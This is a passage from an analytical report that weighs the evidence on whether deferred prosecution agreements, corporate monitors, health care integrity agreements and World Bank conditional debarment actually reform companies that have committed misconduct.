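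Shirley also tested whether a monitor made repeat prosecution less likely than an agreement alone, and found no significant difference. This need not contradict Gallo and her colleagues, who counted all kinds of penalty, whereas Shirley counted only crimes serious enough to prosecute. She also treated all the years after a settlement as a single period, which would dilute any effect that ended when the monitor left.

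Prosecutors have defended these agreements partly as a way to protect innocent employees and shareholders. De Franco, Small and Wahid (2019) tested this in a preliminary draft, *The Effect of Deferred Prosecution Agreements on Firm Performance*, by comparing 109 companies under agreements with 496 that the government prosecuted. The companies with agreements had share returns that were 15.5 percentage points lower after one year and 21.4 points lower after three. After three years, their sales and employment had also fallen behind by about 11 points each.

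Agreements seem to have cost shareholders more than prosecution did, which counts against the view that they are a slap on the wrist. But the larger loss isn't evidence of reform. It could come from expensive compliance work or from investors learning how bad the misconduct was, and the companies that got agreements may have been heading for trouble anyway. Investors may see monitors more favourably than agreements as a whole. Shirley reports that Files, Martin and Sun found in a 2022 working paper that monitored companies paid lower audit fees and that their financial reports gained credibility.

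### Counting repeat offenders

The best-known criticism of these agreements is *Soft on Corporate Crime*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. It covers 535 agreements from 1992 to mid-2019 and identifies 38 companies that faced another federal criminal case after signing one. Of the 38, 24 received at least one more agreement and 25 pleaded guilty to a later crime. Public Citizen concluded that the agreements do not prevent companies from offending again. *Ethics of Deferred Prosecution Agreements for MNEs Culpable of Foreign Corruption* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about multinational enterprises (MNEs), based on legal writing and cases of repeat offending.

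Justice Department officials have been just as confident of the opposite view. In 2012 Lanny Breuer, then head of the Criminal Division, said the agreements had a "truly transformative effect" on companies. In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, called monitors "an effective means of reducing the risk of repeat misconduct".

Neither side had a comparison group. The 38 companies held 78 of the agreements. If every other agreement was with a different company, then about 495 companies signed at least one and roughly 8 per cent of them signed more than one. That rate would look like a success if 16 per cent of similar offenders were caught again after a conviction, and like a failure if only 4 per cent were. Most of the repeat offenders in Shirley's data had also settled through agreements, yet once she allowed for differences between companies, agreements were associated with less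 repeat crime than pleas.

The kind of company matters too. Thirty-six of the 38 companies had appeared on a list of the world's 2,000 largest listed companies, and half were banks or other financial firms. A bank with 200,000 employees in dozens of countries has many more chances to commit a crime than a mid-sized manufacturer, and more regulators watching it.

A count can even make a monitor's success look like a failure. Bristol-Myers Squibb is on the list because it pleaded guilty in 2007, four days before its agreement ended, to lying to the government about a secret deal to keep a generic drug off the market. During the agreement, its monitor had uncovered antitrust violations unrelated to the original fraud, and the company had dismissed its chief executive. The company might have had a cleaner record without a monitor.

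Public Citizen is more persuasive on whether prosecutors carry out their threats. It found only seven companies that the department had punished for breaking an agreement, and only three that the department had prosecuted. It also lists 12 companies that faced a new case before an earlier agreement had expired. Not all of these were breaches, because a new case often concerns old conduct, as with the Swiss bank subsidiaries that settled tax investigations in 2015. But the drilling company Noble committed environmental and maritime crimes in 2012 while bound by a 2010 agreement. It pleaded guilty to them in 2014, and prosecutors did not punish it for the breach. If companies expect breaches to go unpunished, the threat behind an agreement is weaker than its text implies.

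### US policy since 2008

The department changed its policy on monitors several times before anyone had measured their effects. In 2008, under George W. Bush, Craig Morford issued the first detailed rules, which defined the monitor's role but gave little guidance on when to appoint one. About a third of agreements under Barack Obama required a monitor. Companies complained about the cost and about monitors who went beyond their assigned role. In 2018, under Donald Trump, Brian Benczkowski told prosecutors that many cases would not need a monitor and that the scope of any monitorship should match the original problem. Monaco reversed the emphasis in 2021 and 2022, asking prosecutors to consider a monitor in every case and to publish how they select one. Galeotti's 2025 memorandum moved policy back towards fewer and cheaper monitorships.

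Gallo and colleagues argue that these swings support their findings, because if a company's chance of getting a monitor depended partly on who was in office, the monitored companies were not simply the worst ones. But they did not use the swings directly. A stronger study would compare similar settlements signed shortly before and shortly after a policy change, so that little besides the rules differed.

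Prosecutors decided the early terminations that followed Galeotti's memorandum case by case and presumably released the companies they trusted most, so a simple comparison would make early release look more effective than it was. There are also no results to examine yet. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year End Update* (2026) counted 74 publicly resolved corporate cases in 2025, close to the number in earlier years although the sums recovered were lower, and judged it too early to assess the policy changes. If Shirley's estimate of the lag is right, most penalties for misconduct in 2025 will not appear until 2027 at the earliest.

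## Health care companies under corporate integrity agreements

The inspector general's office at the Department of Health and Human Services signed 652 integrity agreements in twelve years, compared with the 59 monitorships that Gallo and her colleagues studied. Researchers know less about what the agreements achieve than about the effects of monitorships. The office keeps detailed records of visits and penalties, but there is little research on whether companies under an agreement billed more honestly or treated patients better.

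### The enforcement record

The fullest count is in *Office of Inspector General's Use of Agreements to Protect the Integrity* (2018), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. It covers July 2005 to July 2017, including the shorter agreements, now usually three years, that the inspector general signs with individual doctors and small businesses. About half of the 652 agreements were with small medical practices, hospitals and nursing homes. Drug manufacturers made up about 6 per cent of the companies but paid 62 per cent of the related settlement money, $11.8 billion out of $19.2 billion.

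Companies under these agreements fall between the worst offenders and the mildest. Officials told GAO that they exclude the riskiest companies outright, and they had excluded 65 that also had Justice Department settlements since fiscal year 2011. In fiscal years 2016 and 2017 they took no further action in 260 other settled cases, though they kept the right to exclude those companies later. When considering an agreement, they began in 2006 to look for at least $100,000 in losses to federal programmes, and in 2014 they raised that to $500,000 for small providers and $1 million for larger ones. A risk to patients could still justify an agreement when losses were lower. The number of agreements in force fell by 44 per cent between 2006 and 2016, which officials attributed to their focus on the riskiest cases.

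The company chooses and pays an outside reviewer, who does most of the checking. GAO counted 173 reviewers, from small regional consultancies to national accounting firms, and one reviewer appeared in 26 agreements. A reviewer with that much business depends on companies continuing to hire it. In the inspector general's office, a manager, four lawyers, an analyst and two paralegals monitored most of the agreements, with some help from other lawyers there. They made 211 site visits under 155 agreements, so about three-quarters of the agreements had no visit in the period, although some of the newest may have had one later. Staff chose sites mainly where they already had concerns.

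The most common breach was sending in a report or review late. The office sent 41 letters demanding penalties. The median demand was $18,000, equal to about a week's delay at the standard rate of $2,500 a day for a late annual report. The office collected about $5.4 million in total, more than half of it from one hospice company. Claims reviews and site visits had shown that the company was overbilling Medicare, and it had failed to fix the billing practices responsible. In that case the checks worked as intended, because they found the kind of problem that had led to the agreement and not just missing paperwork.

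Only four of the 652 agreements ended in exclusion for a breach, and one of those breaches was a failure to pay the settlement. The best-known case is a national chain of dental clinics that mostly treated children on Medicaid. Barnes & Thornburg's *HHS-OIG Flexes Enforcement Muscle on Corporate Integrity Agreements* (2026), a law firm alert, identifies it as CSHM, formerly Small Smiles, which had agreed in 2010 to pay $24 million to settle claims over unnecessary dental work on children. Officials visited the chain ten times. Between March 2012 and January 2014 they sent it five letters threatening exclusion, for breaches that included failing to report serious problems with care. They excluded it for five years in September 2014, two and a half years after the first letter.

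These numbers may be low because most companies comply, as officials told GAO, or because the office misses violations. A late report is much easier to find than a clinic that hides injuries. The excluded companies were a medical equipment supplier, a practice management company, a medical group and the dental chain. None was a hospital or a drug manufacturer, whose exclusion could leave patients without care or medicines. The Center for Medicare Advocacy, which campaigns for patients, suggested in 2018 that the government avoids excluding large nursing home chains because taking over many homes at once would be so hard. If large companies believe this, they have less reason to fear exclusion than a small clinic does.

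GAO also found 15 companies or individuals with more than one agreement, and five agreements that the office had extended because of new settlements. Officials said the repeat agreements mostly involved large corporations and different parts of their business. The small count of 15 doesn't measure how often companies reoffend, because it leaves out those that broke the law again without getting a second agreement, and those that signed in 2016 or 2017 had barely had time to reoffend.

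### Enforcement since 2017

The office now signs far fewer agreements. Bass, Berry & Sims' *HHS-OIG Year in Review* counted 15 corporate integrity agreements in 2025, slightly fewer than in previous years, and three companies that refused one. GAO's lowest annual count was 37, though that included the smaller agreements.

HHS-OIG's public list of penalties and breaches includes four exclusions between April 2019 and September 2021, including those of an ambulance company, a home health business and a maker of prosthetics. It then has no entries until April 2025. The penalties posted in 2025 ranged from $1,600 to $74,000, and the list online in August 2026 had no newer entries. The gap could mean that companies behaved better, that the office enforced less or that it stopped posting cases. The list is incomplete, because it omits the largest recent case.

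Oglethorpe, a psychiatric hospital operator based in Florida, entered a corporate integrity agreement in 2021. HHS-OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement with Oglethorpe, Inc* links it to a $10.25 million settlement over alleged kickbacks to patients and unnecessary admissions. According to the Justice Department's *Oglethorpe Inc. and Top Executives Agree to Pay $32M*, Oglethorpe's consultants found that Medicare had overpaid it for patients who did not qualify for inpatient psychiatric care, and the company knowingly kept the money from 2021 onwards. Four former employees, including a nurse and a chief fiscal officer, sued in 2022 under the whistleblower provisions of the False Claims Act. Oglethorpe, its founder and two other executives settled in May 2026 with no finding of liability.

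Because Oglethorpe had violated its integrity agreement, the company and all three executives also accepted a ten-year exclusion from federal health programmes. The Justice Department's settlement dates their consent to July 2025, four and a half years after the integrity agreement began, and the exclusion started a year later. The reviews detected the problem, but according to the government the company ignored the findings, and former employees took the matter to court. Excluding the executives personally also makes it harder for them to return under a new company name.

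The terms of new agreements have become stricter. Barnes & Thornburg's *OIG Overhauls Corporate Integrity Agreements* (2026) reports that every new agreement requires an independent compliance expert to advise the board, and that companies must report on their use of generative AI. The threat of exclusion that backs the agreements may also change. The trade association LeadingAge reports that in July 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that he was giving the power to exclude companies to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programmes. Until then, only the inspector general had held that power.

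### Nursing homes

Some integrity agreements cover neglect of patients as well as billing. Under these agreements, the inspector general chooses the monitor, usually a specialist in long-term care, and the company pays for it. HHS-OIG's *Nursing Home Corporations Under Quality of Care Corporate Integrity Agreements* (2009) reviewed the 15 nursing home companies that had been under such an agreement for at least a year by December 2006. Together they ran 1,104 homes.

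All 15 companies had improved their structures and procedures. They wrote policies on care, trained staff, opened complaint lines and made a compliance officer responsible for the quality of care, which most had previously left to clinical managers. Managers said the agreements gave them "ammunition" for changes they needed to make, and four companies said the agreements had directly improved care. But the managers were talking to the office that had imposed the agreements, and some of the companies were still under its supervision.

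The monitors' reports are better evidence. The reviewers found 611 pieces of advice in 168 reports and could trace what happened to 485 of them. Companies had acted on 75 per cent of these. Another 18 per cent did not come up again, which the monitors took to mean that the companies had fixed the problem. Monitors had to repeat the other 6 per cent. Three companies resisted at first. The owners of one home tried to replace their monitor, another company refused to pay its monitor, and a third took ten months to sign the monitor's contract. The office refused the owners' request and fined the other two companies, and all three then cooperated. Modest penalties can apparently enforce a duty that is as easy to check as paying a monitor.

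The changes reached individual homes unevenly. Federal rules require every nursing home to have a committee that meets each quarter to find and fix problems with care. The reviewers asked 407 homes for their committee minutes and received some from 350. Across the four largest chains, the share of homes whose minutes consistently showed follow-up on their own plans ranged from 9 to 55 per cent. Some committees may have done the work without writing it down, but the gap between headquarters and the homes also came up in interviews. One administrator had kept the new procedure manuals in her car because she didn't think anything needed to change.

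The review did not assess whether residents received better care. The office had planned to do so using inspection results and clinical data, but decided against it because there was no agreed standard for how much cognitive decline, for example, was acceptable. The lack of a standard is a reason not to grade the homes, but a weaker reason not to check whether they improved relative to other homes. The office published the figures needed to attempt that comparison.

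One index divides the number of violations that routine inspections found at a home by the state average for that year, so a score of 1 is average and a higher score is worse. The Center for Medicare Advocacy noted that companies under agreements mostly scored above 1 and concluded that the agreements had not improved care. That does not follow, because a company can improve and still be worse than average. It is more useful to compare each company's scores before and during its agreement. The table averages the scores of only the four chains with more than 100 homes, because smaller companies' scores vary widely from year to year and the rows for single homes contain repeated values that look like an error.

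| Chain | Agreement | Full years before | Full years during | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 251 homes | April 2001 to April 2006 | 1.13 | 1.12 | 1.21 |
| 138 homes | February 2002 to February 2007 | 1.20 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| 185 homes | April 2002 to April 2007 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.34 |
| 341 homes | April 2004 to April 2007 | 1.03 | 0.86 | 1.12 |

Two chains improved under their agreements, one stayed about the same and one got worse. The largest improvement, at the chain with 341 homes, is hard to attribute to the agreement because the chain's score had been falling since 2001, three years before the agreement began. In 2007, when all four chains spent most or all of the year without supervision, every score was higher (worse) than in 2006. This is consistent with the relapse that Gallo and colleagues suspected after monitors left, but it is only one year of data on four companies.

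The results for pressure ulcers, a common sign of neglect, were similar. Between the last full year before the agreement and the last full year under it, three of the four chains did better than the national trend, by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points, and the other did worse by 0.5 points. These differences are small compared with the national rate of about 10 per cent, and the homes' own staff recorded the data. If the agreements improved care in these chains, the effect was too small or too uneven to see in the published figures.

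### Drug marketing

In January 2009 the drug company Eli Lilly agreed to pay $1.415 billion over its marketing of olanzapine, an antipsychotic sold as Zyprexa, and signed an integrity agreement. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Doctors may legally prescribe a drug for unapproved conditions (off-label use), but companies may not promote it for them. The government said Lilly had promoted olanzapine for uses including dementia, aggression and sleep problems.

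Wang, Studdert and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of federal and state off-label marketing investigations on drug prescribing*, tested whether off-label prescribing fell after the settlement. They used insurance claims for adults from July 2004 to January 2011, covering 25,471 new users of the drug. They counted a prescription as off-label if the patient's records from the previous 180 days showed no approved diagnosis and no other drugs used to treat one. They compared the trend before and after the settlement in states that had joined the federal case, states that had sued Lilly separately and states that had done neither.

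The table gives their results as the average monthly change in the rate of new users.

| States | Off-label, before | Off-label, after | Approved uses, before | Approved uses, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined the federal case | −1.8% | +0.2% | −0.7% | +0.5% |
| Sued separately | −1.9% | −0.6% | −0.8% | −0.4% |
| No investigation | −1.0% | −1.4% | −0.6% | +0.7% |

In the states that had joined the federal case, off-label use had been falling by about 20 per cent a year, but after the settlement it rose by about 2 per cent a year. The settlement probably did not cause the rise, since prescribing for approved uses began to rise at the same time. The changes in the other two groups were not statistically significant, and neither was the change after the separate state settlements, when the monthly decline quickened from 0.8 to 2.6 per cent.

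Comparing states cannot isolate the effect of the integrity agreement, because the agreement bound Lilly in every state. Wang and colleagues expected doctors to hear more about the case in states that had taken part, so the comparison tests the effect of publicity. The agreement's effect could only show up in the change over time, where it cannot be separated from the effects of other events around 2009.

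Prescribing is also an imperfect measure of what the company did. Doctors who began prescribing the drug off-label when Lilly's sales staff were promoting that use could keep doing so for years after the promotion ended. The federal case covered promotion from 1999 to 2005, so the company may have stopped well before it settled. Use was already falling, perhaps because of growing evidence of serious side effects and an FDA warning in 2005 about patients with dementia. In 2009 the FDA began to let companies hand out journal articles about off-label uses, which gave Lilly a legal way to continue some of the promotion. The data came from a commercial insurer and probably included few of the elderly patients with dementia at the centre of the case.

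So Lilly may have obeyed its agreement completely while prescribing hardly changed, or it may have continued as before. Wang and colleagues consider both possible. They point out that olanzapine sales were between $4.7 billion and $5 billion a year from 2008 to 2010, so the federal penalty equaled about three and a half months of sales. What Lilly's sales staff told doctors would be a better measure of its conduct, but insurance claims do not record that.

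Some of the same researchers had previously studied gabapentin, an epilepsy drug sold as Neurontin by Warner-Lambert, now part of Pfizer. Wang and colleagues say in their introduction that off-label prescribing fell nationwide after the settlement, but that cheaper generics arrived at about the same time, so the researchers could not tell which had caused the fall. In their conclusion, they say that neither study found a clear effect of litigation, which is consistent with the introduction if "no clear effect" means that the cause of the fall was uncertain. A company has little reason to promote a drug once generic makers take most of its sales, so gabapentin promotion could have stopped without any reform.

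### Savings after whistleblower lawsuits

The evidence on billing is more encouraging. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis studied four groups of whistleblower lawsuits over Medicare fraud, which involved hundreds of defendants and produced $1.9 billion in settlements. For each group, he compared Medicare spending on the type of care at issue with spending on a weighted mix of similar types of care that the lawsuits had not affected. After subtracting any extra spending on substitute treatments, he estimated that Medicare saved $18.9 billion in the first five years after the lawsuits began, about ten times the settlements.

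Patients do not seem to have been harmed. One group of lawsuits accused hospitals of admitting patients overnight for kyphoplasty, a spinal procedure that often doesn't require an overnight stay. After the lawsuits, patients whom Leder-Luis's model predicted would be harmed by the procedure were 7 per cent less likely to receive it, and those it predicted would benefit were 7 per cent more likely to. Leder-Luis also cites Howard and Desai, who found in 2020 that hospitals under investigation performed fewer angioplasties, a procedure to open blocked arteries.

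The contrast with olanzapine probably has much to do with who controls the behaviour. A hospital decides how to bill for an operation and can change its practice within weeks of hearing from its lawyers, whereas a drug company can only stop encouraging doctors, who still decide what to prescribe. Leder-Luis also chose the largest successful cases for which he had data. Those cases had the most fraud to stop, so smaller ones may save less.

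His estimate measures the change in spending on a type of care across the whole Medicare programme, including at hospitals that nobody sued, so it is not evidence that integrity agreements work. Some defendants signed integrity agreements, but they also paid settlements and legal fees and faced possible triple damages. Any of these could explain why they changed their billing, and the agreements might have added a lot or nothing.

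### What the agreements themselves add

None of these studies isolates the effect of the agreements. A company that signs one almost always also faces a financial settlement and bad publicity, and often gets new managers. In GAO's data, 619 of the 652 agreements accompanied a Justice Department settlement. To separate the effects, researchers would need to compare similar companies that settled similar cases with and without an agreement.

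The office's own thresholds could provide such a comparison. From 2014, a large provider that had cost federal programmes $900,000 would normally have avoided an agreement, while one that had cost them $1.1 million was a candidate for one. The two would otherwise be much alike, so researchers could reasonably attribute a difference in their later billing to the agreement. Medicare already holds the billing data. Companies may bargain over the loss figure to stay below the threshold, and there may be too few cases close to it, but this would still be stronger evidence than interviews with managers or a comparison of all companies under agreements with all those without.

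### The worst nursing homes

CMS's Special Focus Facility programme, for nursing homes with the worst records of serious violations, offers evidence on whether reforms last after supervision ends. It uses no integrity agreements, but it resembles conditional release in that a home leaves, or "graduates", only after it has improved. *CMS's Special Focus Facility Program for Nursing Homes*, a 2025 HHS-OIG report covering 2013 to 2022, found that nearly two-thirds of the homes in the programme improved enough to graduate but soon had the same kind of problems that had put them there.

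Some of this rise and fall might have happened anyway, because CMS selects homes when their records are at their worst. Even so, the result is a warning for officials deciding when to lift a ban, because meeting the government's test was a poor guide to how these homes would behave a few years later.

The homes that kept their improvements had more staff than those that relapsed. The extra staff may have kept care better, or may reflect owners with more money and commitment. The inspector general also found that a handful of owners held many low-quality homes, but CMS did not consider ownership in the programme. When a home in the programme broke the rules, CMS relied heavily on fines, which a home can pay without changing how it operates.

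The inspector general therefore recommended that CMS use more penalties other than fines and consider ownership, for example when selecting homes. CMS rejected both recommendations, and the inspector general closed them in May and June 2026, although neither had been carried out. But CMS agreed to examine how often it had taken tougher action against graduates that slipped back and whether that action had worked. Its next update is due in January 2027.

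## Companies barred from public contracts

The World Bank gives barred contractors a test much like the one US nursing homes had to pass to leave the programme for the worst facilities, but a contractor that fails stays barred. At the end of June 2023, 412 companies and individuals were under penalties that would end only when they met the Bank's conditions, and only 66 of them were working with the Bank to do so. The system is good at keeping companies that have not shown reform away from the Bank's money, but it is much harder to tell whether the companies that return have changed.

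### From accusation to penalty

The World Bank dates from 1945 but had no system for excluding dishonest contractors until 1996. *The World Bank's Sanctions System* (Dubois, Fielder and colleagues, 2018), written by people working for the Bank, links the system's creation to a wider change in attitudes to bribery. Before then, companies commonly paid bribes to win public contracts abroad, and countries including France, Germany and Australia let them deduct the cost from their taxes.

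According to the World Bank's annual report (2023), a case starts when the Bank's investigators find evidence of fraud, corruption, collusion, coercion or obstruction on a Bank-financed project. They can negotiate a settlement or take the evidence to a suspension and debarment officer. If that officer finds the evidence sufficient and recommends a ban of at least six months, the company is immediately barred from new Bank work until the case ends. The company can accept the penalty or contest it before the Sanctions Board, seven people from outside the Bank who consider the case afresh and whose decision is final.

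Few companies contest World Bank penalties. The Bank's *Sanctions System Data Companion Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) counts 850 companies and individuals penalised over public-sector projects between July 2006 and June 2025. Of these, 425 did not contest the officer's recommendation, 263 settled and 162 went to the Board. The Board took about ten months on average to decide a contested case, and the company usually stays suspended meanwhile, which may deter some from contesting.

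The standard penalty is a ban of at least three years with conditional release, according to *Crime and Punishment in Development Banks* by McLean, Ha and Jung. The Bank may instead choose a fixed-term ban if the company already has strong controls or the misconduct was limited to particular individuals. It can permanently bar a company it thinks unlikely to reform. In less serious cases, it can reprimand the company, order repayment, or let the company keep working on condition that it reforms by a deadline.

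Three years is a starting point, but 21 of the 28 debarments that the Bank imposed in fiscal 2025 had shorter minimums. All 28 carried conditional release, and their minimums ranged from 15 months to almost five and a half years, with a median of two years. The Bank banned China National Technical Import & Export Corporation, a state-owned company, for 18 months over alleged fraud affecting three projects in Pakistan, Bangladesh and the Maldives, according to Financial Nigeria's *World Bank debars Chinese state-owned company*. With minimums this short, the conditions matter more than the length of the ban, because a company could easily wait out 18 months.

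The Bank's penalties vary widely, as two cases from fiscal 2023 show. A large Asian engineering firm had advised on a $200 million contract for a wastewater plant without disclosing a possible conflict of interest with a bidder, or payments it had made to third parties. The Bank judged that the firm lacked adequate controls but was willing to improve. It let the firm keep working for two years while the firm built a compliance programme, with an automatic two-year ban if it failed to do so. A West African firm had made false claims in bids for 11 contracts and won nine of them, worth $21.4 million. The firm and its managing director had also made at least 19 corrupt payments, totalling nearly $400,000. The Bank barred both for nine years, its heaviest penalty in five years.

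### What the compliance officer checks

After the World Bank imposes a penalty, its integrity compliance officer writes to the company to explain the conditions and ask for any compliance documents it already has. According to the Bank, the officer decides whether to require an outside expert based on how serious and frequent the misconduct was, how complex the company is, how developed its existing programme is and how long the ban will last. The officer can comment on draft policies, so the company doesn't have to guess what the officer will accept.

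Not every company has to build a full compliance programme. The conditions can be as modest as ethics training or better bidding procedures, and they can include repaying money or helping with other investigations. Barred individuals typically have to complete training and make sure that any company they control has a working compliance programme.

Krawiec objected that companies can easily copy the outward signs of a compliance programme. In slides from the World Bank (2025), Lisa Miller, the Bank's compliance officer, listed evidence that a programme is in use, including business partners or projects the company has turned down over integrity concerns, expense claims it has refused, reports to its hotline, investigations it has carried out, and changes in employee surveys over time. A company can invent such records too, but a record of rejected business is harder to produce than a code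 of conduct, and an official can check it with the people involved.

A contractor barred from Bank projects can still work for other customers, so the officer can also watch its programme deal with real bids, expenses and complaints. The officer may see the staff handle an actual violation, which Arlen and Kahan thought was the best test of them. A regulator would not have this advantage under a complete ban on an activity.

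A company can contest a refusal before the Sanctions Board only by arguing that it was arbitrary. This route seems to get little use. The Bank's data list six cases outside ordinary appeals that the Board decided between fiscal years 2016 and 2025. The World Bank's *Sanctions System Data Companion Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), which covers the same six, describes them as requests to reconsider earlier decisions and disputes over whether one company had succeeded another. The compliance officer's decision therefore seems to be final in practice. Companies may rarely contest refusals because they wait to apply until the officer has told them they are ready, or because few expect to prove that a refusal was arbitrary.

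In November 2025 the Bank announced its first revision in 15 years of the guidelines the officer uses to judge companies (Benitez and Rajan, 2026, *Key Changes In World Bank's New Compliance Updates*). It launched the revised guidelines on 9 December (World Bank Group Sanctions Board, 2026, *Sanctions Board Insights*). The release figures so far therefore describe companies that the officer judged by the old guidelines.

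The Bank can also offer a shorter ban as a reward, which the US health care agreements do not. Its settlement with the Canadian engineering group SNC-Lavalin, over misconduct on a bridge project in Bangladesh and a power project in Cambodia, barred one subsidiary and the companies it controlled for at least ten years. The rest of the group could keep bidding on condition that it reformed. If the group met all the conditions, the penalty would end after eight years, and it did, in April 2021. According to the World Bank's annual report (2021), the group adopted many of the changes that its monitor and the compliance officer had recommended, and gave its chief integrity officer a direct line to the board. The chance to regain access to contracts two years sooner gives a company a strong reason to reform early, but also a reason to merely appear reformed by year eight.

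### Enforcement by other development banks

In 2010 the World Bank agreed with the African, Asian and Inter-American development banks and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development that each would enforce the others' public bans of more than a year. A company that cheats on a road contract in Kenya can therefore lose contracts in Peru and Kazakhstan. A ban costs a company no more than the banned business is worth, and the agreement partly addresses this problem by covering more of the company's business. The World Bank adopted 92 bans from the other banks in fiscal 2021, 49 in 2023 and 20 in 2025.

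The other banks do not enforce bans below the one-year threshold. In fiscal 2024, for example, the Bank settled a fraud case in Somalia by barring a Swiss company and two individuals for ten months, then letting them work for five months on condition that they reformed.

The effects of debarment can reach beyond the banks. In *The World Bank Group* (2026), a summary of the Bank's fiscal 2025 annual report, the law firm Mayer Brown warns that a debarment can come up when a company seeks a loan, a partner or a buyer. It may also count against the company when US agencies assess it as a contractor.

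Not all the other banks share the World Bank's preference for conditional release. Of the 40 bans that the World Bank adopted from them in fiscal 2024 and 2025, 24 had fixed terms, and most of those came from the Inter-American Development Bank. Some companies on the World Bank's list can therefore come off it without proving that they have reformed.

### How many companies come back

The table gives the compliance office's figures for three fiscal years. The 2025 figures come from Mayer Brown's summary, and a dash marks a figure that the summary does not include.

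| | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and individuals newly told of their conditions | 58 | 21 | 31 |
| Worked with the office during the year | 118 | 91 | 101 |
| Released | 30 | 17 | 18 |
| Kept under penalty past the minimum period | 29 | 34 | – |
| Under penalty with conditional release at year end | 400 | 412 | – |
| Of those, working with the office at year end | 72 | 66 | – |

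In each of these years, the office released fewer companies than it added. At the 2023 rate, it would take about 24 years to release everyone then under penalty. Fewer than one in five of those under penalty were working towards release at the end of 2021 or 2023.

These figures make the system look more severe than it is, because many of the 412 companies were still serving their minimum period and could not yet be released. A fairer measure compares the companies the office released in a year with those it kept under penalty past their minimum. By that measure, the office released about half of the eligible companies in 2021 and a third in 2023. The share released on time was probably lower, since some of the released companies had already stayed past their minimum.

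Mayer Brown also reports that by fiscal 2025, 39 per cent of all the companies and individuals the Sanctions Board had ever penalised had won release. The rest include recent cases that had not had time to finish and perhaps some older ones whose fixed-term bans ran out. The figure covers only those that contested their cases, less than a fifth of the total. McLean and her colleagues suggest that companies that do not settle may be used to getting away with misconduct and less willing to correct it. If so, the release rate among companies that settled should be higher.

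### Companies that never apply

Sego Ventures Nigeria Limited received a ban of at least two years in June 2011 and could have applied for release in June 2013. It had still not applied by June 2026, according to the World Bank's (2026) notes on debarred firms. Sealtiel Orozco, an individual whose two-year minimum ended in August 2013, was also still banned. Both bans had by then lasted about 15 years, longer than the nine years the Bank gave the West African firm for 19 corrupt payments.

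In fiscal 2023 the office sent 15 reminders to companies that were not in contact with it, and three responded. A few companies come back very late. In June 2025 the Bank released a state-owned highway company in East Asia and the Pacific after more than ten years under penalty. Mayer Brown takes the case as a sign that early cooperation with the office can speed up release, but a release that took more than a decade is weak evidence for that.

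Some of the companies that have not applied may no longer exist, in which case their presence on the list means little. Others may have enough work from private customers or from governments that pay for their own projects, or may be too small to recover the cost of a compliance programme from the one or two Bank contracts they might win. An AI developer barred from government work would have the same reason not to apply if most of its income came from private customers.

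The Bank has tried to make the choice easier for small companies. Innovative Consulting & Technical Services, a company in Myanmar, worked with a mentor from the French company Schneider Electric and was released in fiscal 2021. Its director wrote that programmes of this size are rare among similar companies, and that its managers and staff faced "a steep learning curve". The Bank chose to publish this account, so the company's experience was likely among the better ones.

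A barred owner might try to start again under a new name. According to its notes, the Bank tries to prevent this by extending bans to any company that the barred company or person controls, and it can also extend them to successors. The Bank barred the Human Resources Development Organization for at least three years and a man who controlled it, Md. Shamsul Alam, for at least four. His longer ban applies to the organisation as long as he controls it, which gives the organisation a reason to remove him that a fine would not. The Bank has to know who controls a company to apply the rule, and an owner could still put a new business in a relative's name.

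Under the usual three-year limit on US debarments, a contractor in Sego's position would probably have regained its eligibility by 2014 without doing anything. A US contractor gains most by reforming before the official decides whether to debar it, or early enough to shorten the ban. After that, its incentive to reform weakens as the end date approaches.

### What release figures can show

Companies that were going to reform anyway are the most likely to apply for release. As a hypothetical example of this selection effect, suppose the Bank bars 100 companies. Forty have already decided to change, so they build a compliance programme and win release, and 4 of them later commit fraud on Bank projects. The other 60 never apply, but 24 of them would have committed fraud again if they had returned. Under fixed-term bans, all 100 would return and 28 would reoffend. Conditional release therefore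 cuts repeat fraud on Bank projects by 86 per cent, from 28 companies to 4, even though the conditions reformed none of them.

This would still be a success for the Bank, which wants to protect its own money, but less of one for everybody else, because the 60 companies could go on cheating customers who do not check the list. The difference between reforming companies and only sorting them matters most when a barred company can do the same harm elsewhere.

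Most of the evidence that companies really changed comes from examples the Bank chose. The French builder Bouygues Bâtiment International won release in January 2023. Its parent, which had over 53,000 staff in more than 60 countries, used the process to introduce reforms across its international business and later volunteered to mentor barred companies. Yooshin Engineering, a Korean company that won release in December 2022 after 30 months, credited the Bank's guidelines and its outside expert with showing it what to do, which is what Ford and Hess hoped a good monitor would achieve. However, both companies had settled with the Bank and had an interest in praising a process that had just restored their eligibility.

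The main figures in the Bank's annual reports do not cover whether companies relapse after release, as nearly two-thirds of the US nursing homes did. But the Bank lists the companies it releases, and the five development banks publish their bans. A researcher could check whether released companies appear in later lists of bans and compare them with companies that returned after a fixed-term ban from the Inter-American Development Bank. The groups would differ in other ways. McLean and her colleagues studied cases from 2003 to 2023 and found that the World Bank imposes longer bans on companies from more corrupt countries and from countries that give more of the contracts to domestic firms. A company with a long ban may therefore return to a market where cheating is easier, which would make long bans look less effective than they are.

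A better comparison is between companies that the Bank barred shortly before it switched to conditional release in 2010 and companies that it barred shortly after. The count would have to include companies that never came back, since leaving them out would bring back the selection effect. It would also have to allow for how many Bank contracts each company won after its ban, because a company that wins none will have a clean record whether or not it has reformed.

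## Experiments on inspection, auditing and supervised reform

The World Bank's records don't show whether its conditions reformed companies or whether those companies would have reformed anyway. Assigning the conditions by lottery could show this, because chance alone would decide which companies faced them. No government has assigned bans by lottery, but researchers have used lotteries to study two parts of the remedy, the independence of outside reviewers and the effect of inspections. The evidence on escalating penalties comes from an economic model and the evidence on supervised reform comes from police departments, so both call for more caution.

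### Who picks and pays the auditor

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, ordered factories that were likely to pollute heavily to hire outside auditors. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the plant's emissions and waste water, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and it could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (nearly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost the auditor about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

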